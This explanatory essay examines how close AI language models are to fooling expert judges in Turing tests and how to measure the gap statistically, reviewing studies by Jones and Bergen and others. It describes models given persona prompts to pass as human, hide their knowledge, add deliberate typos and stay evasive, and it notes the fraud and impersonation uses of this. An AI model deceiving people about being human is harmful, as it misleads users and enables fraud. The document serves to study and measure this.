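# How quickly AI systems are approaching the point of fooling experts in conversation, and how to judge the pace

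## What it would take for a machine to fool an expert

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and for about seventy years no program did convincingly well at it. With the right instructions, several large language models now pass as human in short chats with ordinary people. These models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

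Ordinary people, however, don't test the machine very hard. In the experiments reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), students and paid online participants most often made small talk about the other party's day or job. Someone who knows where these systems are weak and expects to meet one would ask different questions. Whether a machine could fool that person, and how soon, is a separate question from what Turing proposed.

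### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman through typed messages and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

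That question is the criterion, and it has no fixed pass mark because it compares two error rates. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 45% of games, a machine that misleads them in 30% of games falls short. If they mix up the man and the woman in only 20% of games, a machine that misleads them in 25% passes.

Later in the paper Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. The paper doesn't make five minutes or 30% the standard for success, though people often mistake the prediction for the criterion. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that some commentators have even reversed the figure and claimed that Turing predicted a 70% rate of deception.

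The paper is imprecise in other ways. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four versions of the game in it, with different combinations of man, woman and machine as the players, and concludes that Turing was building a thought experiment, not a laboratory protocol. The paper also leaves unclear whether the machine should imitate a woman or a human being in general. Copeland thinks the second is more likely, and nearly everyone who has run the test since has read it that way.

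The machine may cheat, within limits. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined witness (the party answering the questions) pauses for about thirty seconds and then gives an answer that is off by 100. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the witness was a machine.

### One witness or two

Researchers now run the test in two formats. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time, both trying to seem human, and picks which one is human. Interrogators who pick the machine half the time are doing no better than chance, and Jones and Bergen count that as a pass for the machine.

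They also argue that the three-party test is harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In the two-party test, an interrogator inclined to trust people can call everybody human.

Copeland has the opposite worry, that two-party tests are unfair to the machine. His evidence comes from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. In the January 2000 contest, the judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human, presumably because they were determined not to be fooled.

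These positions are compatible. An interrogator facing one witness cannot know how many machines to expect, so the machine's score depends heavily on how trusting the interrogator is. Experts on their guard will mostly be suspicious, which lowers the score. An expert who catches every machine in a two-party test may therefore have shown very little, unless they also recognise the humans.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, gives a further reason to expect this. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary judge compares the witness with other ordinary people without thinking about it. An AI expert who probes aggressively instead compares the witness with an ideally intelligent human, who shows most or all of the features that experts regard as part of intelligence. Many real people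 would fail that comparison. The three-party format guards against this by giving the expert a real person to compare with the machine.

### The jury Turing wanted

Jones and Bergen note that Turing's 1950 paper does not specify whether the participants should be laypeople or experts. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to the Turing Archive catalogue), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. Its members, he said in the transcript that Copeland prints, "should not be expert about machines". The machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of them. Each juror would judge many times and would sometimes be talking to a real man, so jurors could not simply answer "machine"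 every time. Even against that jury, with no questions barred, Turing expected success to take at least a hundred years.

Turing had already made a similar restriction in a 1948 report. It described a small chess experiment in which one player tries to tell whether the opponent is a person or a set of rules that somebody is working through on paper. He specified that the players should be "rather poor", because whether we see intelligence in something depends on our own training as well as on the thing itself. Someone who has found out the rules behind the behaviour is unlikely to call it intelligent, while another person watching the same behaviour may well do so.

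Copeland uses the restriction to reject what he calls "fiendish expert" objections, which are all objections that an expert could unmask the machine by asking it a particular question. The best known comes from Robert French, who pointed out that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one ("bread" speeds up "butter"). An interrogator could measure those reaction times in a sample of people beforehand, and a machine without human experience would not match the pattern. Copeland replies that Turing ruled out experts on machines, that the same reasons rule out experts on minds, and that in any case the interrogator may only ask questions, not bring equipment.

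This works as a defence of Turing, but it also means that a machine could fully meet his standard and still fail to fool an expert. The stricter test is still worth running. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anybody can still reliably tell people from machines, and the answer matters for fraud and impersonation whatever one believes about machine thought. An expert judge here is someone with a relevant skill who has only the conversation to go on, without French's laboratory apparatus.

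### Five kinds of expert

"Expert" covers people with very different advantages.

- AI researchers know how the systems work and where they break. They can type nonsense, or order the witness to ignore its instructions, and watch what happens.
- Practised readers of AI text have seen so much of it that they recognise its habits of phrasing and structure. They may know nothing about how a model works.
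- Subject specialists, such as doctors or mathematicians, can ask about their own field and notice an answer that is fluent and wrong. They can also notice one that is too good for the person the witness is supposed to be.
- Members of a community share knowledge that outsiders lack. Jones and Bergen suspect that their student interrogators did better than their online ones partly because students could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch.
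- People who know the person imitated can compare the witness with one particular human instead of with humans in general.

Suppose a machine is playing Priya, a second-year student at a real university, and an interrogator asks where she eats between lectures. It answers, "usually the noodle place by the library, queue's a nightmare tho". An experienced reader of AI text finds nothing wrong with this reply, which is short, a little careless, sounds mildly annoyed and shows none of the usual signs of AI writing. But another student at the same university knows that the noodle place closed last spring. More natural phrasing would not have fooled that student, but correct local information would have. Even correct local information would not have fooled Priya's flatmate, who knows that she brings her own lunch.

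Some experimental evidence supports the last step. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. The methods for imitating the volunteer failed with the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

The Personal Imitation Game is an experiment in which an interrogator questions someone they know and an impersonator of that person. The impersonator is a human friend in some rounds and a machine in others, which provides the human baseline that Turing's criterion needs and most modern tests have dropped. The organisers had to set a topic for each round, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They also had to forbid questions like what the interrogator gave the person for a birthday, because one such question would expose the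 impersonator. These rules limit how much of an expert's knowledge counts, so a machine that passes has only fooled an interrogator who was not allowed to ask the obvious questions.

### Programs before language models

Machines were fooling some people, including some experts, long before language models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, followed simple rules, and its best-known script played a psychotherapist. People still credited it with human qualities, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Kenneth Colby's PARRY simulated a person with paranoia, and in a study published in 1980, Colby and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists could distinguish it from real people with paranoia. Copeland reports that ten interviews produced five wrong identifications, the number expected from guessing, but that four of the five mistook a human for the computer. The Loebner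 Prize began in 1991 and offered $100,000 for the first program to pass, which nobody had won when Copeland wrote. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, took part in a test at the Royal Society in London. An article summary on BBVA OpenMind describes that event as the first time a machine passed the Turing test.

The Goostman result settled very little. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's prediction, but his criterion was that interrogators should err as often as they do with human impostors. The character also helped the program a great deal, because a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for not knowing things and for answering oddly, as a paranoid patient has an excuse for changing the subject. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said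 About the Imitation Game*, takes to include pretending to be a foreigner, though she still holds that Goostman did not pass. Such an excuse limits what the interrogator can learn, so a success is little evidence of how the program would do in a role that demands knowledge.

Gonçalves argues that nobody has ever run a real Turing test, because Turing wanted a machine that had picked up human fallibility by learning, without special coaching for the game, and every contestant so far has been coached. By this standard language models would not qualify either, since the successful ones were given instructions on what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction. Their position is more useful for judging whether experts can be fooled, because a fraudster would coach the machine too.

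The ELIZA effect is a problem for every test with human judges, and gullibility does not fully explain it. When Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their three-party games as a check, interrogators chose it over the real human 23% of the time. Some said it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like a modern one, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, did not.

### What "the gap is closing quickly" asserts

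The claim that machines are quickly closing the gap with human conversation combines at least five claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

- There is one gap. The five kinds of expert suggest several. Better style helps against a reader of AI text and does nothing against a flatmate, so a machine could draw level with one kind of judge while making no progress with another.
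- The gap can be measured. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *The Turing Test* lists among the standard objections that the test is all-or-nothing, when science needs a test that registers gradual progress. Error rates go some way towards meeting this, provided that a given rate means the same thing from one study to another. With different judges, formats and time limits it may not.
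- It is shrinking. The judges change as well as the machines. Jones and Bergen argue that the test really measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of humans and of AI, and those expectations shift as people get used to chatbots. A model could improve while its results got worse, if the public learned faster.
- It is shrinking fast. This needs a rate, and so at least two comparable measurements at different dates. It also needs some care about causes. The same model can pass with one set of instructions and fail with another, so a sudden jump may mean only that somebody wrote a better prompt.
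- The trend will reach experts. Results with ordinary people cannot establish this on their own. Their error rates can go on rising past the level of guessing: in Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators chose one model over the real human 73% of the time. A higher figure of that kind means that the machine fits ordinary people's expectations of a human better. An AI researcher or a close friend checks for other things, so the distance that remains to them has to be measured with AI researchers and close friends.

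## How the distance between human and machine conversation is measured

Papers on the Turing test report their results in at least five ways, and the same label can have opposite meanings. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse aloud, the "success rate" is the share of responses that judges took for human. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked judges to recognise real online discussions among generated ones, and its "success rate" is the share they got right. A high success rate therefore means the machines did well in the first paper but badly in the second.

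### One witness at a time

The simplest measure is the two-party pass rate:

pass rate = machine witnesses that judges call human ÷ all machine witnesses

The distance between a system and a person depends on how often the same judges accept real people as human, as well as on the system's pass rate. In *Human or Machine?*, the best systems in English and Chinese had nearly the same pass rate, at 37.8% and 36.6%. But the judges accepted real English speakers as human 86.7% of the time and real Chinese speakers only 70% of the time. The English system was therefore about 49 points short of a person, and the Chinese system about 33 points short.

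Detectability brings in the human witnesses. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, define it as the average of two rates of correct answers:

detectability = ½ × (share of humans called human + share of machines called machine)

In their conversation task, judges recognised humans 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, which gives a detectability of 0.57.

Detectability falls to 0.5 when a machine imitates humans perfectly, but also when a judge makes no real attempt to tell them apart. A judge who calls every witness human gets all the humans right and all the machines wrong, which averages to 0.5. Calling every witness a machine or tossing a coin gives the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked that their judges gave both answers about equally often. They also included "catch trials", which an attentive judge should get right, and the judges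 mostly did.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a real case close to the extreme, although it concerns pictures of faces and the judge was itself an AI model. The model accepted 98.5% of the real photographs and flagged 9.1% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o. Those rates average to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet the model answered "AI" six times as often for the fake portraits as for the real ones. It could tell them apart to some degree, but it needed so much evidence before answering "AI" that its average score was barely above chance.

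Detectability scores also depend on how undecided answers are counted. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI teammates into group chats and afterwards asked people to label each teammate "AI", "human" or "not sure". About 16% of the 1,572 labels were "not sure". Counting those as wrong gives a detectability of 0.44, apparently worse than a coin toss, while leaving them out gives 0.52.

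### Two witnesses side by side

In a three-party test the usual measure is the win rate:

win rate = games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human ÷ all games

The interrogator's accuracy is 100% minus the machine's win rate, so a win rate of 40% means an accuracy of 60%. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that, in general, a forced choice between two things measures only the judge's ability to tell them apart, provided the judge doesn't favour one position over the other.

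A high win rate can still result from a poor interrogator or an unconvincing human opponent rather than a good machine. Researchers also disagree on the pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that under some later readings of Turing, a machine passes if judges identify it no more than about two thirds of the time, while Jones and Bergen require a win rate that is not significantly below 50%. The same paper argues that 50% is also the best possible score. A machine that wins 70% of its games can still be distinguished from a person, since anyone who knew about the pattern could reverse the interrogators' verdicts and be right 70% of the time.

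Sociologists who study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group use the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) applied it to a three-party test in Finnish. The judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, for a ratio of 1/36, or 0.03. Any verdict with the lowest confidence rating counted as undecided.

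This is a reasonable way to treat a hesitant guess, but it can give very different groups of judges the same ratio. A group with 10 correct verdicts, none wrong and 26 undecided gets a ratio of 0.28, and so does a group with 23 correct, 13 wrong and no undecided.

### Sensitivity

The measure d′ ("d prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. The theory assumes that every witness leaves the judge with some impression of how machine-like it is. Machines seem more machine-like on average, but both humans and machines vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The judge answers "machine" whenever the impression passes a threshold, which is lower for suspicious judges than for trusting ones. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the judge sets the threshold.

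For one witness at a time:

d′ = z(share of machines called machine) − z(share of humans called machine)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The AI judge of portraits has a sensitivity of about 0.84. With a neutral threshold, that sensitivity would have produced a detectability of 0.66 instead of 0.54.

In a teaching example, Georgeson's *Sensitivity and Bias* compares doctors with an imaginary machine that looks for tumours. The doctors correctly classify 80% of the plates with tumours and 80% of those without. The machine correctly classifies 98% and 62%. Both average 80%, but d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine.

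With two witnesses, the interrogator compares two impressions, each with its own variation. The difference between them varies √2 times as much as a single impression does, and so:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of z, and d′ is √2 times the z of the accuracy. For an accuracy of 83%, about what Jones and Bergen found against ELIZA in 15-minute games, z is 0.954 and d′ is about 1.35. For 60%, z is 0.253 and d′ is about 0.36.

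| Win rate of the machine | Accuracy with two witnesses | d′ | Identification ratio, nobody undecided | Accuracy with one witness, neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 57% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 17% | 83% | 1.35 | 0.66 | 75% |
| 5% | 95% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 88% |

The table quantifies the claim that three-party tests are harder for the machine. An interrogator who identifies the machine 83% of the time when comparing it with a real person would identify it about 75% of the time when judging it on its own. If the machine's win rate is above 50%, d′ is negative. For example, a win rate of 73% gives a d′ of about −0.87.

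Values of d′ from different papers may not be comparable. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had judges choose between two answers but did not divide by √2, so 83% accuracy gives a d′ of 1.91 instead of 1.35. The measure also assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which we can't confirm from simple human-or-machine verdicts. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing the widths requires graded ratings.

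Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With this correction, a judge who makes no mistakes over 20 humans and 20 machines gets a d′ of about 4.0, and a judge who makes none over 100 of each gets about 5.2. The d′ of an expert who never errs therefore depends mostly on the number of trials.

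### Why "no better than chance" is not "the same"

In Jones and Bergen's longer games, GPT-5 won 59% of 150. The 95% confidence interval is 59% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 150), or roughly 51% to 67%, so the true rate could be barely above chance or about two in three. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 385 games. In practice it takes somewhat more, because each interrogator usually plays several games, which aren't independent.

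Small samples make it easy for a model to "pass". A result that doesn't differ significantly from 50% means only that the data are compatible with 50%, and they may also be compatible with 65%. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a non-significant difference as their criterion for passing, and the model met it with 36 games. But the 95% interval around their ratio of 0.03 runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided verdicts count as half right, that range corresponds to an accuracy of 35% to 68%, so Finnish judges may well be able to spot the model two times in three.

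*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of research papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can almost always "replicate" a null result if they keep the samples small enough. Likewise, if a machine passes a test when its results don't differ significantly from those of humans, running fewer games makes it more likely to pass.

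The group chats that Yan and colleagues studied are better evidence of performance near chance. The d′ in these chats was 0.117, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Even the top of that range corresponds to 57% accuracy when choosing between two witnesses.

Equivalence testing checks whether any difference is too small to matter, which is usually what researchers want to know. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard procedure. The researcher first chooses bounds, say 45% and 55%, then tests separately whether the data rule out a true rate of 45% or less and whether they rule out one of 55% or more. If the data rule out both, the rate is equivalent to 50% for practical purposes. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, give a shortcut, which is to check that the 90% interval lies entirely inside the bounds.

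Showing equivalence takes many more games than Turing tests normally include. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, a study needs about 860 games for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points, and about 215 games for ten. Jones and Bergen ran at most 151 games against one machine in a single study. They acknowledge the problem of confirming a null result and partly avoid it by testing whether some machines win significantly more than half their games. An ordinary test can establish that, and such a result is enough to show that the interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the human.

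How wide the bounds should be depends on the use. An accuracy of 55% is of little use for judging one suspicious chat, but it is valuable to a company that can pool hundreds of independent verdicts on the same account. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, reports the tightest bounds that the data support instead of choosing a width. For the Finnish test, those bounds would be about 15 percentage points either side of chance.

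Halsey also recommends Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under exact chance and under some alternative. By convention, a factor of 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. The 33 decided verdicts in the Finnish test favour chance by a factor of about 4.6 if the alternative is that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. That alternative is strange, though, and the factor is only about 1.6 against accuracies between 50% and 70%.

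Very large studies can mislead in the opposite direction. If a machine wins 51% of 10,000 games, the difference from chance is statistically significant but too small to matter for nearly any purpose.

### Checking that the judges are trying

Interrogators who guess at random give every machine a 50% win rate, however bad it is. Jones and Bergen therefore included games with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators can't tell ELIZA from a person, their failure to identify a language model is not evidence of the model's ability.

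The check also gives an upper limit on inattention. If every wrong verdict on ELIZA came from guessing, 83% accuracy means that interrogators guessed in about 34% of games, since half of all guesses are right by luck. If they were equally inattentive against another machine and scored 60%, the attentive ones would have been right about 65% of the time. Inattention on that scale would therefore lower the score somewhat, but it wouldn't account for accuracy as low as 60%.

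Including ELIZA in a test checks whether interrogators are paying attention, but not whether they are skilled. Expert judges would probably identify it as a machine every time, so it wouldn't distinguish careful experts from careless ones. An older language model would be more useful for that.

### What must stay fixed before two results make a trend

A change in the machine's score between two dates reflects progress only if little else has changed.

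- The judges. One model, with nearly the same persona prompt, won 45% of its games with Jones and Bergen's students and 65% with their paid online participants.
- The prompt. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own, from the description of the experiment that human participants received. Other researchers can repeat that procedure without depending on one person's skill at writing prompts. A newer model may write itself a better prompt, however, and the score then reflects both improvements.
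- The length. Its effect isn't even consistent in direction. When Zhang and colleagues ran live tests with a model whose safeguards they had disabled, detection improved with more exchanges. In *The Collective Turing Test*, judges fell towards chance on threads of 16 posts, perhaps because they lost focus. *Human or Machine?* found no significant trend.
- The incentives. Jones and Bergen's students took part for course credit, and the Finnish participants for a chance at a gift card. People with money riding on each verdict may try harder.
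- The human comparison group. In the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues collected, judges recognised conversations between two humans as human only 64% of the time. A machine's win rate will rise if its human opponents become less convincing.

A model's win rate can change because the mix of judges changes. For example, a university might run the same five-minute test every spring with one stored model and one prompt. The model wins 60% of its games against casual interrogators, who ask about things like the weekend, and 30% against practised ones, who type nonsense to test its reaction. In the first year, the organisers advertise on a computing forum, half the interrogators are practised, and the win rate is 45%. In the second year, they recruit through a market research panel, one in ten interrogators is practised, and the win rate is 57%. A newspaper could accurately report that the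 win rate rose twelve points in a year and passed 50%, even though the model had not changed. Win rates reported separately for each group would have stayed at 60% and 30%.

### Judges who learn

Recruiting the same kind of people each year doesn't fully solve this, because people learn. Zhao and colleagues found that judges still gave weight to the length of an answer, which had helped them identify GPT-4 but no longer distinguished GPT-5 from humans. Frequent chatbot users, when asked to pick out the AI's answer, had switched to clues that still worked, such as punctuation and typing errors.

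Deliberate training may help as well. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on spotting AI-generated images that used 50 generated examples and only 7 real ones. Such a course could have taught people to answer "AI" more often, so the researchers calculated d′ separately from the threshold and concluded that the analysts had become better at telling the images apart. The evidence for text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' judges improved only slightly with feedback on practice trials, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

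The best way to account for changes in the judges is to test the same old program in every round. If its score falls, the judges or the conditions have changed, and the newer machines' scores need adjusting. ELIZA's win rate among Jones and Bergen's online participants was 27% in five-minute games and 17% in the later 15-minute ones, but with samples of only 73 and 95 games, the difference could be due to chance.

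Researchers can also measure the text directly. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier that accurately distinguished humans from AI in the same group chats where people did no better than chance. Such a classifier can track changes in the machine's writing without depending on what the public expects, but it can't show whether a person would notice them.

### Where the scale runs out

Once interrogators do no better than chance, the win rate can't show further differences between models. Two models may both win 50% of their games even though one leaves traces that a slightly better interrogator would catch and the other leaves none. To tell them apart, researchers need better interrogators, longer games, or an estimate of how much evidence each message provides. Predictions from scaling laws are based on such estimates.

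For experts, the more immediate problem is that accuracy barely changes when d′ is high. If a machine improves enough to lower an expert's d′ from 5 to 3.5, the expert's accuracy in a three-party test falls from 99.98% to 99.3%, a change nobody would notice in a hundred games. A later improvement of the same size, from 1.5 to 0, lowers accuracy from 86% to 50%, the same as guessing. Experts could therefore keep catching every machine for years while the distance shrinks steadily, and then lose the ability over a few model releases.

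## Live tests with ordinary interrogators

The first mass test of language models was an online game, described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). More than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a machine and then guessed which it was. The machines were several language models, including GPT-4, each playing a character with a name, job, city and temperament. The designers gave them local news, slowed their replies to human typing speed and had some of them leave the chat if a player was offensive. In the first month, players recognised humans 73% of the time and machines 60% of the time, so the machines' pass rate was 40% and d′ was about 0.87.

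Players had little evidence to judge by, since each side usually sent only four or five messages of up to 100 characters. The humans were also a poor baseline because many pretended to be machines for fun, using phrases like "As an AI language model". When a real machine wrote something senseless, some players took it for a human imitating a machine badly.

The game still helps show what gave machines away in 2023. Players who commented on spelling caught only 55% of the machines, because the designers had told the machines to make mistakes. Very polite players caught 52%, while rude players caught 64%. Players who asked for something chatbots normally refuse to do caught 65%, and those who brought up geopolitical conflicts caught 68%. Asking about relationships, opinions or religion made almost no difference.

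### Two-party tests of GPT-4

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, gave interrogators more time. Their first public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), allowed conversations of up to five minutes, with up to 300 characters per message. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

For the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once. They adapted the best prompt from the first test, which had the model play a young person who writes briefly, uses slang, misspells words and doesn't take the game very seriously. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

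Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%, but it was significantly below the result for real people. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.34, so GPT-4 would probably have lost a three-party test, with the same interrogators picking it out from a real person about 60% of the time. GPT-4o later reached 77% in the two-party format, well above the rate for real people with the earlier interrogators.

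### The three-party test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported three-party results in March 2025. The journal version, published in May 2026, added a set of longer games. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* then announced the findings as new, but the best-known figure, a 73% win rate for GPT-4.5, describes a model from early 2025.

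The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators had five minutes for both conversations. Nobody learned after a round whether their verdict was right. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, each played with two prompts. The bare prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also contained the instructions given to human participants, recent news and, for the student games, the psychology department's current courses. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In an earlier exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, the persona prompt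 and these two models had done best.

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, bare | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, bare | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, bare | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

In the five-minute games overall, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. GPT-4o won 21% and ELIZA 23%. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. The prompt mattered more than the model here. GPT-4.5 gained 37 points from the persona, but with the bare prompt it led GPT-4o by only about 14.

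The students did better than the Prolific participants against every machine. Shared knowledge of the campus may partly explain this, but probably not fully, because the students were more accurate with nearly every type of question. Their human witnesses were also fellow students, who may have been easier for them to recognise.

### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen classified the questions in the five-minute games. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked directly whether the witness was human. They tested the witness's awareness of its situation, such as the weather or what was on the screen, in 13% of games, and its knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

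Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to override the model's instructions. Both approaches were rare, and it isn't clear that they caused the success, because the people who think of them may be better interrogators anyway. Self-reported knowledge of language models made no consistent difference to accuracy.

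Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, though in the 2024 two-party study, interrogators who asked them were right 75% of the time, one of the best figures for any approach. The format and the models both changed between the studies, so the difference doesn't prove that such questions stopped working. It wouldn't be surprising if they had, because models learn from an enormous amount of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and a good imitation of that writing is enough to answer them.

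When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or how the conversation flowed. Explanations for accurate verdicts, however, tended to concern how directly the witness dealt with questions, or something the witness didn't know. To pass, a machine has to hide most of its knowledge, and interrogators sometimes caught one that revealed too much.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

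Five minutes gives an interrogator in a three-party test little time to question two witnesses. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to continue for the full 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

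GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% are not comparable, because the 73% includes students, while only Prolific participants played the longer games. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 had won 76%, which makes the apparent drop larger. But LLaMa and ELIZA, which had not changed between the two sets of games, also dropped, by 9 and 11 points. The likely causes are the longer games, different interrogators or chance. If GPT-4.5 had also lost ten points, it would have won about 66%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-5's result.

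GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage because Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt for how well it worked with earlier models. A prompt chosen for GPT-5 might have done better. They also found that interrogators who spent longer with LLaMa in the five-minute games were more accurate, which fits the idea that extra time helps interrogators.

Whether a lower win rate is a worse result also depends on the goal. For a fraudster, the ideal machine is one that people pick as the human more often than they pick a real person. If the goal is to be indistinguishable from a human, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 because its d′ was closer to zero. GPT-4.5 scored about −0.98 with Prolific participants, and GPT-5 scored about −0.33.

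### A test in Finnish

All these tests took place in English, the language best represented in the models' training data. Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it has much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Earlier experiments had also shown that passing as a majority Finn was hard even for second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland.

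The test took place online over two weeks in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Each of the 36 participants judged one game while answering questions in another. A judge typed a question, saw the human's and the model's answers together, chose which one seemed human, and gave a reason. Games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the average judge asked only about five questions, so the interrogation was not necessarily much more thorough than Jones and Bergen's.

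The model wrote its own persona prompt, which described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. The prompt also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a clue that judges might have used, but it's unclear how much that helped the model.

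The judges' final verdicts were no better than chance, with an identification ratio of 0.03. Their verdicts on individual questions were similar, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

The judges' reasons help to explain this. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, in 23 verdicts, of which only 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. The model said not to stress so much about what other people think, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, in tidy standard Finnish. The judge took the model for the human because of the missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

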